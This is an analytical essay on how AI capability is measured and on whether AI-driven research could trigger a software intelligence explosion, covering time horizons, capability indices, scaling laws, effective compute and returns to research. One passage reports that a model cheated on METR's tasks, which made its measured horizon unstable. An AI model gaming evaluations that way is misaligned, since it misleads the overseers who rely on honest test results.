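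Their models predicted success on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy scores. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore track ability well but have partly wrong labels in minutes and hours.

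This matters for the future of the measure, because longer tasks might fall on another flat stretch or on a steep one. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the roughly straight relationship to continue. It already fails in some other fields, such as video understanding, where METR found little correlation between human time and AI success. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some simple spatial tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, while other tasks would take people an extremely long time and AI hardly any. METR's tasks are also all scored automatically, and training by trial and error works best on that kind of task.

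### What "general" should mean

Neither measure starts from a definition of intelligence. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces how machine-learning researchers developed benchmarks to compare systems on practical applications. Averaging many such tests gives a broad measure of performance, but the result depends on which tests people chose to build. The ECI's selection of tests, for example, probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

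In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what its designers built in), its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two programs with the same priors play chess equally well, but one learned from a thousand games and the other from a billion, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet rejects skill itself as the measure because a developer can use unlimited practice or built-in knowledge to make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks without much intelligence.

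Algorithmic efficiency, like Chollet's notion, compares the resources needed to reach the same result, but it counts only compute, whereas he would also count data and built-in knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. The feedback loop depends on whether AI can do research, however it acquired the skill. Chollet's distinction would matter if progress depended on research problems unlike anything in the training data.

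Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use human ability as the standard instead. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. It draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities based on decades of human testing, and scores AI from 0 to 100 per cent across ten domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with a long history of test construction and a clearly specified comparison group. It objects that the definition does not say whether performance in response to prompts is enough, and that the designers chose and weighted the tests for machines themselves, although they did not devise the underlying theory.

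The weighting matters because AI abilities are uneven. In the same assessment, AI systems had strong knowledge but serious deficits in long-term memory. If ten domains count equally, a system that scores 90 per cent in each gets the same total as one with full marks in nine and zero in memory, but only the first could do a job that requires learning from last week's mistakes. The score also stops at 100 per cent, so it cannot be the growing quantity in a model where AI far exceeds human ability.

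One response is to use more than one number. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) condenses the ten domains into two dimensions, which correspond to reasoning and accumulated knowledge. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of Epoch AI's benchmark data that also finds two main components. The first is close to their general score, and the second is "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models. In Ho and colleagues' own results, Claude models also score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images.

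Despite these objections, a single number explains 81 per cent of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Comparing AI with people is harder because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and difficult for AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore adds human test-takers and rates each one on four abilities instead of one.

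The good fit also comes from models that companies have trained in broadly similar ways. Abilities that have risen together so far could become less correlated if AI research improves some much faster than others.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by replacing capability with two variables. Narrow capability, C₁, is the ability to improve AI algorithms. Broad capability, C₂, is the ability to produce economic output. Only C₁ feeds back into research. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in efficiency is therefore the earlier one with C₁ in place of general capability:

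E = (elasticity of dA/dt to A) + (elasticity of dA/dt to C₁) × (elasticity of C₁ to A) > 1.

Broad capability does not appear in it at all. How fast C₂ grows depends on how fast efficiency grows and on how much each gain in efficiency still adds to C₂:

growth rate of C₂ = (elasticity of C₂ to A) × (growth rate of A).

If that elasticity changes as A rises, the change can cancel an acceleration or create one. Cunningham and colleagues call its rate of change the superelasticity, s, which is the percentage change in the elasticity for each 1 per cent rise in A. Broad capability accelerates when

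E + s > 1.

Suppose that E is 1.2 and s is −0.3. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 15 per cent but cuts the elasticity of C₂ by about 19 per cent, so the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7 per cent. AI research would speed up while AI's effect on the economy grew more slowly. If instead E is 0.9 and s is 0.2, efficiency growth slows while broad capability accelerates, for example because each improvement removes one of the last obstacles to using AI in many jobs.

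Cunningham and colleagues find the narrow case plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and because a shortage of data may hold back other practical skills. They also call the clean division a strong simplification. Much of programming and mathematics is easy to check, as is algorithm tuning, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy, though very unevenly. Gains could later spread to tasks that are harder to check.

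The model also suggests measuring broad capability, C₂, by economic value, so that C₂ doubles when output does. Neither the ECI nor METR's horizon measures this. METR chose its tasks with AI research in mind, so its horizon is closer to a measure of C₁. A steep rise in the horizon is therefore good evidence about the research loop but weaker evidence about everything else.

### When a measure runs off its scale

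Ord gives an example in which capability becomes infinite without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. If a system fails in 40 per cent of its working hours, and this share falls by 10 percentage points a year, its reliability rises in a straight line from 60 per cent to 100 per cent over four years. The mean time between failures, T, is 1 divided by the failure rate, so it goes from 2.5 hours to 3.3, 5 and 10, and becomes infinite at the end of year four. T follows the equation dT/dt = 0.1T², which is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

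METR's horizon behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test set, however long they were. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less compute. Even unlimited effective compute might not help with work whose quality nobody can check automatically.

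The measure becomes unstable long before the horizon reaches infinity. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. METR said the figures were not robust. The two larger values are longer than any task in the set, so they are extrapolated from the curve. If the curve is about as steep as it was for the models of 2025, horizons of 11, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of about 57, 87 and 95 per cent on an eight-hour task. The rise from 87 to 95 per cent almost quadruples the horizon. Reclassifying a few runs can therefore change the horizon by several doublings.

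A different problem is that a model's score can depend on its harness, the software that supplies its inputs and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark descended from Chollet's work, puts AI into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model.

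ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the figure for comparing models from different companies. This fits Chollet's definition, since a tailored harness can contain some of its designers' knowledge. For a model of AI research, the higher score may be more relevant, because a company automating its own research will use its best harness. A time series that switches from one harness to the other would be misleading, since the change of software would look like a jump in the model's ability. A score of 99.9 per cent also leaves the benchmark almost no room to show that a later system is better.

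### What survives a change of scale

Any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores leaves the ranking unchanged, so Astra stays above GPT-5 whether the scale is the ECI or its exponential. Rescaling can, however, change the size of the gap. Percentages are especially sensitive to rescaling because they require a meaningful zero. GPT-5 is 15 per cent above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published ECI, but about 46 per cent above it on the original scale of Ho and colleagues.

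Singular growth is more robust. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Similar measures become infinite at the same date or not at all. Efficiency and its logarithm are similar, while mean time between failures and reliability are not. For power functions the effect is easy to calculate. If dA/dt = kA^p and someone measures A^m instead, with m positive, the growth exponent becomes

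1 + (p − 1)/m.

An exponent of 1.2 for A becomes 1.1 for A² and 1.4 for the square root of A. The exponent stays on the same side of 1. The date of the blow-up also stays the same, because raising A to the power m multiplies the starting growth rate by m, which offsets the change in the exponent.

Taking logarithms can be more misleading. With p = 1.2, the percentage growth rate of A rises from the start, but that of log A falls until A reaches about 148 and then rises. Someone tracking log A would at first report a slowdown, while someone tracking A would report an acceleration. Anyone who claims that capability is accelerating in percentage terms therefore needs to specify the scale, whereas efficiency already has one.

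In the research loop, the choice of capability scale partly cancels out because capability appears twice in the chain from efficiency to new discoveries, once as an output and once as an input. In the earlier example, efficiency raised capability with an elasticity of 2, and capability raised the flow of discoveries with an elasticity of 0.2. If researchers squared their capability measure, these elasticities would become 4 and 0.1, and their product would still be 0.4. Researchers can therefore test for acceleration in efficiency without settling what one unit of capability is. The cancellation fails if the two estimates concern different capabilities, for instance if one measures how efficiency raises benchmark scores and the other measures how discoveries depend on a skill that those benchmarks leave out.

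## Scaling laws and effective compute

The earlier research-loop example assumed that efficiency raises capability with an elasticity of 2. Efficiency is hard to observe, but training compute is easier to measure, and researchers have studied for years how performance responds to it. If tripling efficiency improves a model as much as tripling its training compute, those studies also show how much an efficiency gain raises capability.

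The main tool for modeling AI capability growth is the scaling law, an equation that predicts an AI model's performance from the resources used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results.

### The Chinchilla law and its re-fit

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how far its predictions are from the real text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each and described the results with the equation

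loss = L_min + u/N^x + v/D^y.

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to be estimated. L_min is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms, one from having too small a model and one from too little training, make up the reducible loss.

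Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a fixed compute budget forces a tradeoff between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that when the budget grows tenfold, the model should become 5.5 times as large and the number of tokens should grow 1.8 times. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same amount of compute.

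*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the equation. The original paper's constants matched the data poorly because the fitting software had stopped too early and the paper had rounded its exponents. Its error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

| Fit | L_min | u | x | v | y |
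|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The practical advice still holds under the re-fit, which implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70.

The exponents determine how much compute it takes to reduce the loss. If developers split the compute budget optimally, the reducible loss is proportional to T^(−z), where T is training compute and z = xy/(x + y). Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^(1/z) times as much compute, which is about 90 times with the original exponents (z = 0.155) and 49 times with the re-fitted ones (z = 0.178).

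The two fits also give different estimates of how much loss is left to remove. For Chinchilla itself, the original constants give a reducible loss of 0.23 and the re-fit gives 0.16, out of a total of a little under 2. On the re-fit, using 49 times as much compute would lower Chinchilla's total loss by only about 4 per cent. The equation does not predict whether a model with 4 per cent less loss is slightly more useful or can do things its predecessor could not.

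### Reinforcement learning and inference

Capability gains now come from reinforcement learning (RL) as well as pretraining. In RL, a model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining compute stalled, and that since late 2024 developers have used RL to teach models to reason at length before they answer. Companies have published little about how RL scales, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models.

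Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one AI chip. They fitted the share of problems a model solves, its pass rate, with a curve that levels off:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start)/(1 + (T½/T)^b).

T is now RL compute, T½ is the amount that achieves half of the total gain, and b sets the steepness. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

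The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Several other popular changes mostly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute ended up worse with more. So a ceiling estimated for one recipe is weak evidence about the limits of RL in general. A pass rate also has to level off somewhere below 100 per cent, whatever the recipe.

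It is also hard to tell from a short run whether performance will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the levelling-off curve above and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. Both fitted almost equally well. They then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions held up well on mathematics, which both runs had trained on, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

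Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size for RL follows a power law in training compute, much as it does in pretraining. This helps developers choose a model size for a given compute budget, but it does not establish how much performance would improve with a larger budget.

Developers can also use more compute at inference, by letting a trained model reason for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares scaling RL with scaling inference, using OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. RL compute typically has to rise 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. He thinks RL could grow so fast only because it started from a very low base. Khatri and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that used 3.75 per cent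 as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Its RL compute could therefore rise about 27-fold before it equalled pretraining, but a 10,000-fold rise would take 375 times the pretraining compute. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will need ever longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they run the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that more inference is often the cheaper route for tasks that a model can already solve with enough of it. But it points out that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls quickly, that there is little data on RL scaling, and that RL has probably become much more efficient since the models Ord studied. It also argues that RL lets models do tasks that were previously impossible with any amount of inference.

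The results of Cheng and colleagues support that last point only in some cases. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, RL raised the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. On mathematics, the more common result was a higher success rate on a single attempt but a lower share of problems solved at least once in 1,024. The BoxNet gain need not mean that the model learned a new method, since RL may have made it use a rare method more often.

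### Two senses of diminishing returns

People use "diminishing returns" to mean either that each equal step in capability requires a multiple of the compute used for the last one, or that progress slows over time. The first can be true without the second. Suppose one step costs $10 million in compute, the next $100 million and the next $1 billion. If spending on compute rises tenfold every 18 months, a new step still arrives every 18 months.

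Ord objects to how much compute progress requires, and the steady pace of progress does not resolve that objection. To sustain that pace, training compute would have to keep growing 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the historical range, which amounts to more than three-million-fold in a decade. Progress that depends on growing compute slows as soon as that growth slows, unless efficiency grows faster to compensate.

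There is a separate question about what each step is worth. Sinha and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that small gains in accuracy on a single step compound over long tasks. If a model has the same chance ε of failing at every step and cannot recover from a failure, it finishes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. It therefore has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps:

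| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent doubles the length of task it can handle, even though its score on a benchmark of short questions barely changes. A flattening benchmark curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that improving AI is becoming less useful.

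If failures per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the task length would take 49 to 90 times the compute. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, that would take two and a half to three years. Even if efficiency also tripled every year, it would take at least a year and a half. METR's time horizon has doubled much faster, every 131 days since 2023, according to figures used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). So compounding across steps cannot explain the trend by itself. Failures per step must have fallen much faster than the loss, or models must have become better at detecting and correcting their own mistakes.

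### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A × T. If a developer uses 10 times as much training compute, with methods that need a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises 30-fold. The definition has no absolute scale, so only ratios between two dates or two models are meaningful.

Effective compute is useful if capability depends on efficiency (A) and training compute (T) only through their product. The elasticity of capability to efficiency then equals its elasticity to training compute, which researchers can estimate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, they find that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each e-fold (2.718-fold) increase in training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling and 15 points per tenfold increase.

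The relationship between score and the logarithm of compute has looked close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about as many points for large models as for small ones. Each additional point therefore takes more compute than the last, but there is no sign that a given multiple of compute adds fewer points as models grow.

Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds 9 to 10.5 points a year. A yearly tripling of efficiency adds another 7. Together they imply a rise of 16 to 18 points a year, compared with the 14 to 15 that Epoch AI has measured for the best models since 2024. The two figures are fairly close given how rough the inputs are, but the agreement depends on which estimate of efficiency growth one uses, and these estimates vary a lot.

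### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Most estimates treat efficiency as a residual. Researchers estimate how much extra compute alone should have improved models, then attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Economists measure productivity in the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The residual also includes the effects of anything the researchers leave out, such as better data, and of errors in the compute figures.

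The common estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others. Tadepalli reports that they used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to efficiency growing between about 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

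Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues took a more direct approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They retrained old model designs with and without certain innovations, measured how much compute each one saved, and extrapolated the savings to the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues put the resulting growth in efficiency at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. This method can show which innovations mattered, but it misses any that the researchers did not test, and its estimates for the largest models, which people care most about, rely on extrapolation.

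Both studies cover pretraining. For the whole training process, which includes RL, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate 3.5-fold a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho put it at tenfold in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*. Using the slope of 6.5 points, each estimate implies a different rise in the ECI:

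| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied ECI points per year, with compute growing 4–5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 12–13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, frontier | 2.5× | 15–16 |
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 16–18 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Whole process | 3.5× | 17–19 |
| Ho, 2026 | Whole process | 10× | 24–25 |

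Taken at face value, the 14 to 15 points a year that Epoch AI measured favour the lower estimates and rule out the highest. However, the last column assumes that compute kept growing at its historical rate, and few data are available on the training compute of models released since 2024. If Ord is right that pretraining stalled, efficiency may have contributed more. With no growth in training compute, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would produce 15 points a year, the top of the measured range. The index therefore implies that effective compute grew around nine- or tenfold a year, but it does not separate out the contribution of algorithms.

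The slope itself may be too steep. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and to use better methods. Unless the comparison controls for this, it attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, and multiplying by the slope then counts part of the algorithmic progress twice. That could explain why most rows are higher than the measured rise.

Another approach looks at the cost of running models rather than training them. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Gundlach and others that the price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.2-fold a year among openly released models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Raw prices fell much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test. Part of the difference comes from hardware and pricing, and part comes from developers spending extra training compute to make a smaller model as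 good as a large one, which lowers the cost of inference without any new idea. Using falling prices to measure algorithmic progress therefore overestimates it.

Tadepalli averages this estimate with three others, including one for image recognition, and gets growth of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The average is convenient for modelling, but the four estimates measure different things, and averaging them does not clarify which one belongs in the research loop.

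Improvements in training data complicate all of these estimates. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025) that they account for much of the progress people credit to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues count as data improvements both the filtering of web text for pretraining and the large sums companies spend on material for later training. They expect filtering to be a one-time gain, since there is a limit to how clean a text collection can get, but developers can keep producing new RL problems, perhaps with AI's help. If Millidge is right, past efficiency growth partly reflects spending on data, and an AI that invented algorithms without new data would not sustain that pace.

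### Gains that need scale

Multiplying A by T assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for every model. Gundlach and colleagues contradict this. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The remaining factor of 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year, came from changes that help models of every size equally.

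The gain from Chinchilla's finding about data depends on scale, because Kaplan's rule leaves large models much shorter of data than small ones. Suppose Kaplan's rule and the best rule agree at some small compute budget. With the re-fitted constants, switching from Kaplan's rule to the best rule is equivalent to having about 2.4 times as much compute at 1,000 times that budget, and about 23 times as much at a million times that budget.

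Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a deliberately extreme formula for capability:

C = min(A, T) × T.

If compute T is 100 and efficiency A is 20, capability C is 2,000. Raising A to 100 raises C to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000, because the model is too small to use the better algorithms. If T then also grows to 1,000, C rises to 1,000,000. For any given T, better algorithms cannot raise C above T².

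In such a world the residual method would give badly misleading results. Researchers would calculate efficiency as C/T, which equals T whenever algorithms are ahead of compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, measured efficiency would also grow 4.5-fold a year, even if nobody had discovered anything. A forecaster who extended that trend after compute stopped growing would predict rapid progress, but capability would stand still. This is the most serious problem with applying the historical estimates to a software intelligence explosion, in which physical compute is constant by definition.

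Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply to this argument. Algorithms may favour large scale because researchers have been looking for ones that do. While compute keeps growing, companies have little reason to search for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount, and they cannot test methods that need far more compute than they have. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers could look for methods suited to smaller training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Compute at the frontier has never stayed fixed for long, so the historical record cannot show how well that search would go.

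### If compute slows down

Slower growth in training compute would slow capability gains, even if compute never stopped growing. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and compute for the largest training runs cannot grow faster than that stock indefinitely. If training compute grew 3.3-fold a year, it would add just under 8 ECI points a year instead of 9 to 10.5. If it stopped growing and efficiency still tripled each year, the index would rise by about 7 points a year, roughly half its recent pace.

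A similar calculation applies to time horizons. Tadepalli uses Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizon, though his own range is 31 to 71 per cent. If growth in compute accounted for the rest and compute stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285.

These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reject that assumption in their own forecast. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute for experiments. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore double the time each horizon doubling takes. When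 they apply this to OpenAI's projections of its own compute, in which growth slows, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80 per cent reliability about seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest.

The forecast shows how much the straight line on METR's chart depends on compute growth. It is not evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because the model rules one out by assuming that algorithmic progress depends on compute. If AI systems could find better algorithms without more compute for experiments, the proportionality between algorithmic progress and compute would break down, and the delay would be shorter than seven years.

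## Diminishing returns to research

How quickly algorithms improve depends on how much research goes into them and how hard the next improvement is to find. Most models of a software intelligence explosion describe this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, for the productivity of a whole economy:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of the technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that scales the rate of progress. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

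The duplication parameter, λ, accounts for the effort lost when people do research in parallel. Two teams may test the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's result. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as many researchers.

The idea-difficulty parameter, β, describes how past discoveries affect later ones. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δR^λ A^(−β). With a constant number of researchers, efficiency grows exponentially if β = 0. If β = 0.5, the growth rate falls by about 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles. If β = 1, research adds the same amount to efficiency every month, so growth is linear.

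To keep the growth rate steady, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so research effort must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time efficiency doubles. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, combines the two effects. If r is 0.5, research effort must quadruple with each doubling of efficiency. If r is 1, it must double, and if r is 2, it must rise by 41 per cent. When research effort grows at a steady rate, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

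### The record in other fields

Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for diminishing returns in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In their best-known example, Moore's law, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in plant breeding, measured as growth in crop yields per unit of research effort, fell by about 5 per cent a year, and it fell at a similar rate in medical research on cancer and heart disease.

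Productivity in the US economy as a whole grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Assuming λ = 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate r at about 0.32. At that value, each doubling of productivity raises the research effort needed to sustain the same growth rate almost ninefold.

Chip density doubled some 20 times over about four decades, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5 for chips, roughly 15 times its value for the whole economy. Each doubling of density therefore needed only about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before, although research productivity fell steeply in both cases. The research input is estimated from spending. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that spending covers equipment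 as well as people, so r would be lower if only the labour grew.

The evidence for the whole economy is also weaker than it looks. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted a version of the Jones law with random variation to the same US data and got an r of about 0.25. But research input and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The estimates could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. More researchers presumably do help, but these data can't establish that.

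### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

In all these fields, the number of researchers depended on budgets, schools and population. If AI did all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C, the size of the workforce would depend on the technology itself. Ord writes research labour as compute times efficiency, R = CA, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Substituting this into the Jones law gives

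dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the growth equation from earlier, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is greater than 1. The same condition follows from comparing the AI workforce with the workforce needed to keep up the old growth rate. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles, while the workforce needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). If that factor is less than 2, there are more researchers than needed and growth speeds up.

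Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the effect of diminishing returns with a toy model in the Forethought report on a software intelligence explosion. A single AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both cases, but only in the first case does the number of papers needed grow faster than the number of AIs.

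Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.42, and each doubling takes 94 per cent as long as the one before. With r = 0.83, β is about 0.60, and each doubling takes 107 per cent as long. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| Returns to research r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, λ = 0.5 | Same, λ = 1 | Months for ten doublings, λ = 0.5 |
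|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 116% | 135% | 21 |
| 0.83 | 107% | 115% | 14 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| 1.2 | 94% | 89% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 79% | 63% | 4.4 |

Near r = 1, the difference between acceleration and slowdown amounts to months over ten doublings (a thousandfold gain), so crossing the threshold would be hard to notice. The table also shows that r alone does not determine how fast progress accelerates. The acceleration depends on λ − β, which equals λ(1 − 1/r), so for the same r it is much weaker when λ is small.

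The derivation assumes that AI does all the research and that the supply of experiments doesn't limit it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) get the same condition if research labour can easily replace compute, and a stricter one otherwise. Tadepalli adds a second condition, on how quickly AI takes over the tasks humans still do.

Another difficulty with the step R = CA is that the number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on how efficiently trained models run (inference efficiency), but nearly all estimates of r use training efficiency. Chan and colleagues offer two ways to justify the step. One is to measure A by inference efficiency, so the workforce grows in proportion to A by definition. The other is to assume that a gain in training efficiency produces more capable researchers, and that their usefulness rises in proportion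 to the gain. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

If useful research labour instead grows as A^c, the condition for acceleration becomes c × r > 1. With r = 1.2, a c of 0.7 would turn an acceleration into a slowdown. Nobody has measured c, and c could also be above 1, because a cleverer researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Ord treats the calculation as a lower bound because it describes only an explosion in the amount of labour, and AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

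### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r uses the growth rates of efficiency and research input. When efficiency grows at a constant rate, δR^λ A^(−β) must be constant too. That requires λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of A, so

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R).

For the US economy, this gives 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27, close to the more careful estimates.

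The method fails when growth is not steady. Suppose a laboratory keeps its staff constant while efficiency rises by 50 per cent one year and 40 per cent the next. Research input has not grown, so dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives infinite returns, even though progress is slowing.

Computer chess shows how far off the simple method can be with real data. Erdil and colleagues used data from 2013 to 2024 on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its Elo gains into efficiency gains, at about 99 points per doubling, and measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. A statistical fit to 255 data points doesn't require steady growth, and it gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with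 a standard error of 0.15. The simple method's estimate of r was too high by a factor of about three, and was above 1 when it should have been below.

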